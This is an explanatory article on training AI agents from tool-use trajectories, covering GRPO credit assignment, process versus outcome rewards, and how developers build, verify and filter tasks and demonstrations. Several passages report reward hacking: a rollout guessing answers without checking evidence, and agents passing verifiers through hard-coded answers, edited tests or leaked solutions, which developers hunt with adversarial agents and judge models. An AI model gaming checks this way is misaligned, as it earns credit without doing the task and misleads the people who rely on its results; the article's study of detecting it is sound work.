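# Training AI agents on tool-use trajectories and rewarding the process as well as the answer

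## Trajectories, rewards and the stages of training an agent

An AI agent is a system that works on a task over several steps, acts on something outside itself, and adjusts to the results. Most agents today are built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that reads text and writes more of it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model can only write, so a program called the harness builds the prompt, runs any tool calls in the model's output, adds the results to the prompt and repeats this until the task ends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The tools can be anything with a software interface, such as a web search, a customer database or a code interpreter.

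Researchers built early agents of this kind by prompting, showing a general-purpose model a few worked examples and letting it continue in the same style. Developers now train models for the job, adjusting their parameters (the numbers inside the model) to make the desired behaviour more probable. Training requires records of agents attempting tasks and a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Checking only the result is easy, but it passes an agent that guessed correctly and fails one that got nine steps right and the tenth wrong. Researchers have therefore also tried scoring the individual steps, with mixed success.

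### A trajectory written out

Much later work took its format from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At each step, the agent has a context, which is everything it has observed and done so far, and a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible next action a probability in that context. During training, "the policy" means the language model. *ReAct* added reasoning as another kind of action. A thought doesn't change the outside world, so it returns no observation and only adds to the context on which the next action depends.

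For example, on 20 November a customer asks an online shop's assistant whether a recent purchase can still be returned. A careful agent might proceed like this.

| Step | Reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer depends on when the order arrived. | Look up the order | Delivered on 3 November |
| 2 | Now the length of the return window. | Open the returns policy | Customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery |
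| 3 | From 3 to 20 November is 17 days, which is inside 30. | Answer: yes | (none) |

The table is a trajectory, the full record of one attempt at a task. Each row is a step, and what a tool returns is an observation. The reasoning column is the agent's chain of thought, the text it writes before it acts or answers, which the customer normally wouldn't see. Researchers call a trajectory a rollout when the policy being trained produces it.

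### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict text from a huge general corpus and acquires most of its abilities. The resulting base model is fluent and has broad knowledge, but it is not yet fitted to any particular task, and it is poorly prepared for agent work. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) note in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that developers usually pretrain on short stretches of text, typically 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and that the corpora contain almost no agent interactions. A base model may have been trained on thousands of returns policies but hardly any examples of a database lookup followed by its result.

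Mid-training is meant to fill the gap with large amounts of long, task-like data, including some trajectories. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training. According to Singhal and colleagues, frontier models now include such a stage.

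In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate chosen examples token by token. For an agent, an example is a trajectory like the one in the table. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), SFT mostly brings out and formats abilities that the base model already has. Because SFT teaches by imitation, a model that has only seen lookups succeed has no example to follow when the order number turns out to be wrong. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives this trouble with new situations and unforeseen errors as the main reason for going on to reinforcement learning.

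In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) learns from its own attempts (rollouts). Each rollout receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded behaviour more probable. Developers have to decide what earns a reward, but they don't have to write out the right trajectory in advance.

### What a reward can look at

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or the final state of the world. A process reward depends on the steps the agent took to get there. The distinction comes from work on school mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared supervising the final result with supervising each step of the reasoning, including the last.

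Outcome rewards are easy to compute when there is a verifier, a program or model that checks whether a final result is correct. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verifier's output as the reward. In the simplest version, an answer earns 1 if it is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for this version.

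An agent's final result can be a changed database as well as a sentence. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents with a retail section much like the example above, scores each task by multiplying two checks, each worth 0 or 1. The final database must be identical to the one correct database, and the agent's messages must contain all the information the user needed. In one task, the agent has to record exactly one return and mention two amounts of money, 54.04 and 41.64. The score does not depend on which records the agent read or in what order.

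Scoring individual steps requires a way to judge an unfinished attempt. The scorer may be a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score each step, or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's work against written criteria.

In a page of arithmetic, "the process" can only mean the written reasoning. With an agent, people use the term for at least three things: the private reasoning text, the actions the agent took, and the link between the evidence it found and the answer it gave. In the returns example, these are the reasoning column, the two lookups, and the fact that "yes" follows from the delivery date and the 30-day rule.

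An agent's chain of thought can easily differ from what the agent did. For example, it can cite a policy that the agent never opened. Because models' explanations are not always faithful to whatever produced the answer, *GroundEval* (2026) scores the observable record of the agent's actions and leaves out its private reasoning. Developers have another reason to treat the chain of thought with care. They also read it to find out what a model is doing, and grading it may change its monitorability, which is how well a reader can do this.

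An agent's actions also differ from the evidence for its answer. Suppose the agent opens last year's returns policy by mistake. The page may well determine the answer, but it supports no claim about this year's rules. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its survey of agent records around the point that a tool output "can influence a decision without justifying it". An answer is grounded when something the agent observed during the trajectory supports it. A tidy list of tool calls or a persuasive chain of thought is not enough to establish that.

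### Four rollouts and one reward each

Now let the policy attempt the returns question four times. The right answer is yes, and the verifier looks at nothing else.

| Rollout | What the agent does | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Looks up the order, reads the policy, counts 17 days | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| B | Checks nothing | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| C | Looks up the order correctly, then misreads 3 November as 3 October | No | 0 | −1 |
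| D | Repeats the same search until it runs out of steps | None | 0 | −1 |

The last column needs explaining. A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy task every attempt earns it. What the algorithm needs is the advantage: how much better a rollout did than the average from the same starting point. An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network to predict that average. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same task and compares them with each other:

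advantage of rollout i = (reward of rollout i − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A and B get (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and C and D get (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1. Two variants change the size of these values but not their signs. Software that uses the sample standard deviation, about 0.58, gives ±0.87. Some researchers, including Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, leave out the division, which would give ±0.5.

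Dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for tasks on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. If only one rollout in four had succeeded, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success would get an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts this bias among GRPO's trade-offs. When all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

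The algorithm then applies each rollout's advantage to that rollout's tokens. *DRACO* (2026) describes the advantage as a multiplier on each token's update. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect. SFT can be described the same way, with the multiplier fixed at 1 for every token of every example. The algorithm trains only on tokens that the policy wrote. It masks observations such as the delivery date, which came from the database, because the model should not learn to produce them. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference version, but neither affects how it divides credit within a rollout.

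*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that under GRPO, with a reward only at the end, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler. GRPO can therefore rank whole rollouts against each other, but it does not divide credit between the good and bad steps within one.

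### The two faults

The first thing lost in the example is the difference between A and B. B guessed correctly without checking anything, and training reinforces its guess as much overall as A's two lookups and count of the days. Each token of B's "yes" is even reinforced more strongly than each token of A's lookups, because the original GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each output, which spreads the same weight over fewer tokens in a short rollout.

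C has the opposite problem, because a correct step is penalised. Its order lookup, the same one A made, was the right move and returned the right record. Only the reading of the date was wrong. The −1 applies equally to the lookup and the misreading, so this rollout makes the model a little less likely to look up orders. C also scores no higher than D, which achieved nothing. Jung and colleagues describe both problems in general terms, noting that a uniform advantage can reinforce mistakes in successful trajectories and penalise useful progress in failed ones.

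Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused a success or a failure, and it gets harder as trajectories get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns for agent trajectories. Agents in one software-engineering set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. If such a run fails because of one bad tool call at turn 3, dozens of sound actions after it receive the same penalty.

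In the long run, this may matter less for C than one rollout suggests. The method underlying GRPO is noisy on any single rollout but roughly right on average. Over thousands of tasks, rollouts that include the order lookup should succeed more often than those that do not, so training should favor the lookup overall. The noise still wastes some training, and on long trajectories it can waste a great deal.

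B is a harder case. Suppose nine in ten orders in the training set are still returnable. A policy that always answers yes earns 0.9 on average, and so does a policy that checks every order but misreads one in ten and gets it wrong. The outcome reward cannot separate them, however many rollouts the developers run. A policy that checked flawlessly would earn 1.0 and eventually win, but the whole difference would come from the one order in ten that can't be returned. Settling on "yes" is a small instance of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend.

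A reward on individual steps could address either fault. Crediting C's lookup because lookups make a right answer more likely gives the algorithm a denser signal for the existing goal of answering correctly. Marking B down for answering without evidence, even when the answer is right, adds a training goal that the final check never measured. The shop may well want this added goal, since it has to stand behind what its assistant tells customers.

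## How tasks and trajectories are made and filtered

The returns question works as a training task because it has an order database that answers queries, a policy to read, and a known right answer for the verifier. Developers have to build all of this for every task, and a large training run needs many tasks. The AI company Reflection describes this work in detail in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers its first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Reflection gathered several million candidate tasks from open-source collections, commercial vendors and its own generators, and kept nearly one million. Training produced over 100 million rollouts in four weeks, or roughly a hundred attempts per task, so the model may encounter the same flaw in a task a hundred times.

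### Finding or inventing a task

Software tasks are easy to find because public code repositories record every past change. Reflection restored a repository to its state before a change and set the task of making that change again. To prepare the task, an AI agent read the old code, the tests that came with the change and the list of other software the project needed. It then installed everything, wrote a verifier, ran it and fixed what broke. The result was a container image (a frozen copy of a working set-up) with a problem statement, the old code, the verifier and a reference solution taken from the project's history.

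Reflection also invented software tasks by having an agent delete a substantial feature and its tests from a working project. The task was to put the feature back. These tasks were larger, but a copy of the deleted code could survive somewhere in the image. Reflection scanned for such copies and had adversarial agents look for leftovers that would help them pass.

Developers often write questions for search agents by starting from the answer. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (MiroMind, 2026), a report on a family of research agents, describes building a tree of facts with the answer at its root. A model first has to identify the answer from only the facts directly connected to it, to check that the question will have only one answer. A language model then writes the question from the facts furthest from the root, so the agent has to work back to the answer one fact at a time. Reflection tried a related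 method and found that the questions were mostly too easy for Beam by the end of training.

In *ASTRA*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with tools and derived user requests from them. They collected documentation for 19,036 tools on 1,585 servers and had a language model propose plausible sequences of tools for each server. They merged these sequences into a graph of which tool can follow which, took random walks through it to get candidate sequences, and had the model write user requests that each sequence would satisfy. They kept requests that were clear, realistic and hard to meet without tools.

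### Making the tools respond

For many of these tools, Tian and colleagues had documentation but no working copy, so they used a language model to invent responses consistent with the earlier ones. To imitate unreliable services, they made calls to these simulated tools fail 20% of the time. This method takes little work, but there is no real database for a verifier to inspect.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers therefore generated tools as executable Python code. They broke a question into sub-questions with known answers, had a model write a tool for each, and accepted the tool if its output contained the expected answer. This test is weak because a function that returned the right answer whatever the agent asked would pass. When several sub-questions shared one tool, they reran all of the queries, which makes this fault less likely.

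### Testing the verifier

Reflection's basic test for a software task was to run the verifier before and after the reference change. The verifier had to fail on the old code and pass on the new code, and the change could not break behaviour that had worked before. For terminal tasks, where the agent types commands, a script containing the reference solution had to score 1.0 in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to score 0.0 in all five. These checks catch verifiers that always pass, always fail or give different results on different runs. However, they test the verifier on only two candidate solutions, and an agent can write many others.

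On those other solutions, a verifier can reject correct work, for example because a hidden test expects a function name that the problem statement never mentioned. It can also accept incomplete work because no test covers one of the requirements. Reflection gave each fault its own judge model:

- The ambiguity judge looked for test requirements that nothing in the statement or the existing code justified. Where practical, it wrote a different but equally reasonable solution and ran it to show that the verifier turned it down.
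- The verifier-strength judge listed the task's requirements before it saw the hidden tests, then looked for a test that enforced each one. It also tried to write faulty solutions that would pass.

A cheaper review came before these audits. Judges assessed each task without seeing the reference solution, using three independent calls per criterion. One valid negative verdict was enough to reject a task.

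A judge may miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the task. For Reflection's office tasks, such as preparing a report or a spreadsheet, an agent wrote each task and a judge from the same model family sent back comments for up to ten rounds of revision. A different model family then voted on the accepted tasks, and only about 42% passed. The vote was strict and probably rejected some sound tasks. But an agent that can revise ten times against the same judge may also end up satisfying the judge without fixing the task.

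Office work has no test suite, so a judge model scores it against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. To find rubrics that an agent could exploit, Reflection had one judge check the work against the criteria and another check whether it achieved its professional purpose, and treated the rubric as suspect when the two disagreed.

Even a correct verifier can reward guessing. Reflection removed yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and questions with unusually common answers, such as 0, 1 or π, from its mathematics and science tasks. This filter would exclude the returns question, on which rollout B earned full reward by guessing. Reflection also required that the expected answers to general tool-use tasks could not be guessed from the prompt. Such filtering keeps training from rewarding guesses, but it also excludes yes-or-no questions, which a shop's assistant often has to answer.

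Reference answers can also be wrong. Reflection dropped mathematics and science questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, since that pattern is often a sign of a wrong reference answer. This filter would miss errors that affected both models' scores equally.

### Attempts, difficulty and reward hacks

The next filter uses the results of models attempting the tasks. Because GRPO needs rollouts with different rewards, Reflection looked for tasks that its model solved only some of the time. It removed software tasks that a reference model solved reliably and terminal tasks that a strong model never solved in a fixed number of tries. Reflection concedes that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible, so the second rule removes some of the hardest valid tasks along with the broken ones. Tasks also become easier for the model during training. Beam could reliably solve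 about 10% of the competitive-programming problems at the start and about 70% by the end.

To find tasks open to reward hacking, Reflection built an agent solely to get full marks for wrong or incomplete solutions. It gave the agent a list of known tricks and removed every terminal task where the agent succeeded. It also graded software tasks in a separate environment, so that an agent couldn't tamper with the verifier, and deleted the part of each repository's history that contained the real change.

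Some hacks appeared only during training, so for software and terminal tasks, a judge examined rollouts that had passed the verifier. Any rollout it flagged lost its whole correctness score. As the model found new hacks, reflection updated the judge's instructions and removed the tasks where those hacks had appeared. The model had therefore already earned reward from some hacks before anyone wrote a rule against them.

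The judge in these two domains received only the final patch, meaning the submitted code changes. It could detect a hard-coded answer or an edited test, but a patch copied from a leaked solution might look clean, because the fault would lie in how the agent got it. For office work, Reflection inspected both the trajectory and the finished document, partly to catch claims the sources didn't support.

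Another filter compared tasks with each other and with the benchmarks that Reflection used for evaluation. It measured the overlap in seven-character strings, with a stricter limit for matches to a benchmark. This finds copies and light edits but, as the report says, does not assess meaning, so a paraphrase or translation of a benchmark question can pass the filter.

### Demonstrations for imitation

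Supervised fine-tuning also needs finished trajectories that are worth copying. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, produced 30,395 of them by three routes.

| Route | Environment | Source of the task | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring existing systems | Eight families of software that other people had built | An agent explores, and a model turns what it achieved into a request | 13,824 |
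| Single synthetic services | Services that a model wrote and an automated audit tested | A model writes a request to fit the starting data, with a program to check each requirement | 8,026 |
| Combined synthetic services | 246 combinations of two to four synthetic services | A model writes requests that depend on links between the services | 8,545 |

In the first route, an agent explores a system and achieves something, such as changing a record, before a model writes a request for that outcome. Every request is therefore known to be achievable. The researchers then reset the system, run an agent on the request, and keep the new trajectory if it reaches the same outcome. On the synthetic routes, a trajectory counts only if it passes every check. If a change that the user asks for is already in place at the start, the researchers regenerate the task so that an agent can't succeed by doing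 nothing.

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight coding model, on the full set. Its score rose from 52.4 to 85.1 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench; from 30.4 to 60.6 on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), another test of tool use; and from 16.9 to 52.8 on a third benchmark, MCP-Atlas. Further training on pairs of better and worse decisions at the same point in a task raised the three scores to 88.2, 62.8 and 56.2. The full mixture of routes did best among those they tried for fine-tuning.

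In the researchers' first route, the agent that makes the final trajectory uses a guide drawn from the exploration, and they remove the guide before training. The student therefore trains on the actions without the hints that may have prompted them. A check that each tool call's arguments agree with earlier observations partly addresses this problem.

Trajectories from strong models need cleaning even when the models were given no hints. MiroMind found that raw trajectories frequently contained repeated text, malformed tool calls, calls to tools that didn't exist, and failures to retry after an error. It removed these faults with fixed rules, which can detect a wrong tool name but not a well-formed search that was pointless. For mid-training, MiroMind took single turns from successful trajectories, had a model improve each one given everything that came before it, and trained only on the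 rewritten turns rather than on whole trajectories.

Reflection used judge models to detect subtler faults. In its demonstrations of general tool use, every reported fact had to come from a tool's output, and the reasoning had to fit the action that followed. Some open-source trajectories had no reasoning, so Reflection had it added afterwards and graded it for consistency with the actions. This added reasoning can explain an action but did not influence the choice of action.

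Tian and colleagues gave each trajectory seven scores, for qualities such as planning, concise tool use and the final answer, and averaged them. The average can hide a serious fault, since a trajectory with six perfect scores and a zero for the final answer still gets 6/7, or about 0.86. One of the seven scores is the share of tool calls that succeed, so a failure that the researchers injected lowers a trajectory's score even if the agent recovers well.

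Fine-tuning on these trajectories raised the multi-turn BFCL score of the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, from 44.5 to 48.5, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 58.1. But on tasks where a needed function is missing, the model's score fell from 39.5 to 25.5 after fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning raised it to 56.0. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on these tasks also fell after fine-tuning, from 52.5 to 40.0. Perhaps the demonstrations did more to teach the models to call tools than to notice when no suitable tool was available.

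### Repairing poor trajectories

Filtering discards most of a model's trajectories on questions that are difficult for it, because those trajectories are its worst. *Guided by Trajectories* (Gong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) proposes AutoTraj, a method that repairs poor trajectories instead. The researchers generated several attempts at each of 10,000 questions. They marked every attempt with a wrong answer as low quality and scored those with right answers on confidence, length and lack of repetition. A language model then rewrote the low-quality attempts, and the researchers kept the rewrites that passed the same scoring.

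The confidence score drops to zero if the text contains a word such as "maybe", "perhaps" or "recheck". The ideal length is the length of the shortest correct attempt. Oddly, rollout B's bare guess would therefore get full marks, while rollout A would lose some for being longer, and more if the agent had paused to recheck the date.

AutoTraj used about 13,000 trajectories for fine-tuning, against 54,000 for a rival method called Tool-Star, and scored higher after reinforcement learning (34.4 against 32.0, averaged over nine benchmarks). The two methods differ in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the repairs alone. In a closer comparison on four benchmarks, the average after fine-tuning was 28.84 with repaired trajectories and 28.77 without them. The repairs raised scores on three of the four by 0.3 to 1.8 points. Getting one fewer problem right on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics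 competition, cancelled almost all of that gain, so there is little evidence either way on whether repair helps.

### Why success is not enough

All of these pipelines keep a trajectory mainly because it succeeded. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trajectory2Gym* that success doesn't show what a model would learn from an episode. Of the 34,772 candidate trajectories that had passed their checks, 40.9% contained at most two decisions to learn from, and only 10.0% contained an approved decision after a real error. Training a model to imitate such a pool gives it many short, smooth episodes and few examples of recovery.

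They also point out that an action can work without being justified. In one of their examples, a customer asks to exchange a bottle and a lamp, then confirms only the lamp. The shop's software accepts an exchange of both items or of the lamp alone, so a filter that checks only whether the call ran would keep either one.

Hu and colleagues therefore decide separately for each step whether the model should imitate it. A step gets a mask of 1 or 0:

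mask = task succeeded × required steps occurred in order × this action ran without error × this action had visible support

Each factor is 1 or 0, so a step is excluded if any factor is 0. A tool call has visible support if the tool was available to the agent and every identifier in the call had already appeared in something the agent could see. This prevents hidden guides from supporting a training step. For example, a call is excluded if it uses an order number known only to whoever collected the data.

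A step with a mask of 0 stays in the text that the model reads, but the model doesn't learn to produce it. For example, if a search by email address finds no customer, the failed search and its error message remain as context for the recovery, and training applies to what the agent did next, such as asking for a name and postcode.

The support test checks only where an identifier came from; the factors for success and order cover what the customer wanted. In the lamp example, the bottle's identifier may well have been visible, so the filter depends on the task's own rules to reject the double exchange. The filter discards failed trajectories entirely, because their first factor is 0, so it would discard Rollout C's correct order lookup along with its misread date. It would keep Rollout B unless the task listed the lookup as a required step.

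To fill the gaps in the pool, Hu and colleagues generated new tasks around rare sequences, such as an error followed by a clarification and a retry. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another open-weight model, describes how developers similarly used a preliminary model to find the decisions where agents tend to fail and made training examples for them. Hu and colleagues tested each of their choices on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaging scores over two customer-service benchmarks and BFCL.

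| Choice | Without it | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating tasks for rare sequences | 69.08 | 72.63 | 3.55 |
| Training only on supported steps | 65.22 | 67.97 | 2.75 |
| Selecting for varied sequences instead of at random | 68.23 | 70.55 | 2.32 |
| Giving each trajectory equal weight | 59.94 | 67.97 | 8.04 |

Each figure comes from one training run, and a single airline task in one benchmark moves the average by 0.56 points, so the smaller gains are suggestive at best. The first comparison also added data, which may explain part of its gain. The largest effect came from changing how much each trajectory counted in training, rather than which steps the model imitated. One trajectory can become several training examples, so an ordinary average over examples gives long conversations more influence than short ones. Weighting each trajectory equally raised one of the customer-service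 scores from 52.5 to 74.2 on the same data. The average fell from 72.3 to 70.6 and then 69.4 as the researchers raised the target from two trajectories per sequence to three and then four.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TopoCurate*, compare successful trajectories with other attempts at the same task. They merge steps from different attempts into one graph when both the action and the observation are similar, then estimate the chance of success at each point from the attempts that passed through it. They prefer successful trajectories in which the agent recovered after its chance of success fell, took few detours, or took an unusual branch that worked. A trajectory in which the agent doubted itself, rechecked and recovered would do well by these criteria but badly under AutoTraj's scoring.

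For an 8-billion-parameter model, this selection raised the average success rate on τ²-bench from 45.1% with success filtering alone to 47.0%. Removing any one of the three features lowered the average. It fell to 43.1% without the preference for unusual branches and 43.5% without the preference for direct routes, both worse than success filtering alone, and to 45.6% without recovery. On BFCL, which the training data did not cover, the selection made little difference to this model.

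Yang and colleagues use the same graph to choose tasks for reinforcement learning, favouring tasks with many branches that lead to failure and several routes to success. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 67.6%, compared with 63.2% without the graph. In a narrower test, two runs started from the same fine-tuned model and differed only in how the researchers picked the tasks. After 60 training steps, the gain was 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points in each of the three domains.

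The graph's success estimates come from the same final check that the simpler filters use, so an attempt that skips a lookup and happens to reach the right answer still counts as a success. If few other attempts took that shortcut, the preference for unusual branches makes the trajectory more likely to enter the training set.

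## Training on trajectories before reinforcement learning

Before reinforcement learning, developers can use trajectories in both mid-training and supervised fine-tuning. Both stages train the model to predict the next token, and they differ mainly in how much data they use and what other data accompanies the trajectories.

### From trajectory to loss

A language model trains on sequences of tokens, so a program first converts each trajectory into a single sequence. The sequence starts with the instructions and tool descriptions, followed by the user's request, then the reasoning, tool calls and observations in order. Markers show where each part begins and who produced it. This layout has to match the one used when the agent runs. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a fully open model with about 7 billion parameters, reports that format mismatches substantially lowered agents' performance.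 The model's developers converted older tool-call formats to a single standard and discarded trajectories in which they could not match calls to results.

The training program then computes a loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting the chosen tokens:

loss = − Σₜ mₜ × log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns to it given all earlier tokens. The mask mₜ is 1 if the agent wrote the token and 0 otherwise. A token with mₜ = 1 adds 0.11 to the loss if p is 0.9, and 2.30 if p is 0.1. Software usually divides the total by the number of tokens with mₜ = 1.

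For the returns question, with invented but plausible lengths, the mask would look like this.

| Part of the sequence | Written by | Tokens | mₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool descriptions | Developer | 600 | 0 |
| Question about the return | Customer | 20 | 0 |
| Reasoning and order lookup | Agent | 30 | 1 |
| Order record | Database | 150 | 0 |
| Reasoning and request for the policy | Agent | 25 | 1 |
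| Returns policy | Document store | 900 | 0 |
| Reasoning and answer | Agent | 45 | 1 |

Only 100 of the 1,770 tokens count toward the loss. A filter on single steps, such as the one in *Trajectory2Gym*, would set the mask to 0 for some of the agent's own tokens as well.

### Why the model reads tool outputs but does not imitate them

The masked tokens still affect training, because the probability of every later token depends on them. The model learns to write "17 days" after a record that gives 3 November as the delivery date, and would have to write a different number after a record with a different date. As in reinforcement learning, the mask only keeps the model from being trained to predict the date itself, since that would train it to make up evidence.

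Some developers do train on tool outputs, because an agent that can predict what a command will return may plan better. *ZGCM-1* describes training the model to predict tool outputs during mid-training but not during fine-tuning.

Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA mid-trained a version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, once with tool outputs included in the loss and once with them masked. They then fine-tuned both models the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes real problems in public code, the model trained to predict tool outputs solved 27.5% and the one trained with masking solved 37.8%. The researchers suggest that file dumps and test logs are long and noisy, and that predicting them takes capacity away from learning the agent's actions.

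That is a large difference given that trajectories made up only about a tenth of the data. But it comes from one run of each version, and the researchers conclude only that training on tool outputs did not work "out of the box". In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) used the ordinary next-token loss on synthetic trajectories and still improved their 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.432 to 0.538 on the part of BFCL that uses real-world functions. However, they compared it with a base model that had no such training, so the result doesn't show whether masking would have done better.

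### NVIDIA's mid-training recipe

The masking test was part of a larger project. In October 2026, Singhal and colleagues published the recipe for a whole mid-training stage, including its data sources and the share of each.

| Source | Share of tokens | Tokens in the longest run (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed code changes, with related issues and discussion | 40.8% | 205.2 |
| Whole code repositories | 20.0% | 100.7 |
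| Text repeated from pretraining | 20.0% | 100.7 |
| Agent trajectories | 10.0% | 50.3 |
| Other long-context data | 5.0% | 25.2 |
| Multi-file edits and file histories | 3.0% | 15.1 |
| Build and system logs | 1.2% | 6.1 |

Programmers produced most of this material in the course of their work. The repeated pretraining text is included so the model keeps its general abilities.

The stage trains on sequences of up to 256K tokens, compared with 8K in Nemotron's pretraining. Whole repositories and long file histories do not fit into 8K tokens, so a model in pretraining rarely sees a function together with distant code that depends on it. To make use of the longer sequences, the researchers kept only repositories in which at least 20% of the files import another file (10% for Ruby), and placed connected files next to each other. They also masked text not worth learning, such as timestamps.

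The trajectory collection holds more than a million attempts, made with over ten different harnesses. NVIDIA reserves its best trajectories for fine-tuning and uses the rest here, including some from older teacher models (the models whose behaviour the student imitates). The filters target four kinds of fault:

- solutions the agent found in the project's Git history (its record of past changes) or on the internet
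- unfinished attempts
- malformed tool calls
- loops in which the agent kept inspecting the same files

The filters removed only 8,935 of the 859,176 trajectories in an early snapshot. Of those removed, 6,960 were unfinished and 1,959 were loops that ended in failure. Only 16 were removed for any other fault, including leaked solutions. Leaks may have been rare in this collection, or the filter may have missed most of them.

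### What the trajectories add

To measure the effect of the trajectories, the researchers mid-trained the smaller Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens, once with trajectories in the data and once without. They then gave both versions and the original base model the same 100-billion-token fine-tuning. The scores are average success rates for single attempts. Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.

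| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Without trajectories | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| With trajectories | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the natural data alone added 0.8 points and the trajectories added another 3.0. This is notable because the model later trained on far more trajectory data in fine-tuning, where its scores had nearly levelled off. The researchers did not test whether using the same number of tokens for longer fine-tuning would have worked as well.

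The Terminal-Bench column is harder to interpret. The drop to 18.5 suggests that natural data alone made the model worse, but each row is a single training run, and the researchers warn that differences of one or two points may be noise, especially on this benchmark. The model with trajectories loses its advantage when an agent gets eight attempts per task and needs only one success, scoring 43.8 against the base model's 44.9.

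The clearest benefit appeared when the researchers changed the harness. Averaged over six harnesses, the SWE-bench Verified score was 48.1 without mid-training, 49.9 with natural data only and 59.8 with trajectories. Much of the gain may therefore come from familiarity with different ways of calling tools. The researchers didn't train a model on trajectories from only one harness, so they can't separate the effect of harness variety from the effect of trajectories themselves.

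A longer run, starting from a version of the model that could already handle long contexts, went up to 500 billion tokens.

| Mid-training tokens (billions) | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7 | 55.8 | 32.0 | 22.6 |
| 100 | 64.1 | 57.4 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| 300 | 63.5 | 62.0 | 36.3 | 24.9 |
| 500 | 64.5 | 62.8 | 35.5 | 23.6 |

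Most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro came in the first 100 billion tokens, while the multilingual score kept rising after that. The share of SWE-bench Pro attempts that failed because the agent filled the context window also fell, from 4.1% to 0.6%.

Results on the larger Nemotron 3.5 Super, with 120 billion parameters, were mixed. After 280 billion tokens of mid-training and the full fine-tuning, its score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks, rose from 11.7 to 15.7, but its score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 53.9 to 51.8.

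Mid-training also reduced general ability. For the smaller model, the researchers chose a fairly high mid-training learning rate (the size of each update) because it favours agent skills. In a test at that rate, before any fine-tuning, the model's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 fell from 79.7 to 61.7, even though a fifth of the data was repeated from pretraining.

### Why trajectories stay a small share

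Although trajectories may give most of the gain, Singhal and colleagues keep them to between 10% and 15% of the blend. A blend made mostly of trajectories would amount to a very long fine-tuning stage, and they limit the share because long imitation can reduce what reinforcement learning adds later.

*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) attributes this to a loss of plasticity, meaning that later training is less able to change the model. After excessive fine-tuning, models assigned too much probability to their preferred tokens, and their parameters settled where further optimisation was difficult. The proposed remedy is to blend the fine-tuned model with its base model and reset selected neurons. This improved later reinforcement learning on mathematics and agent tasks, so the damage is at least partly reversible.

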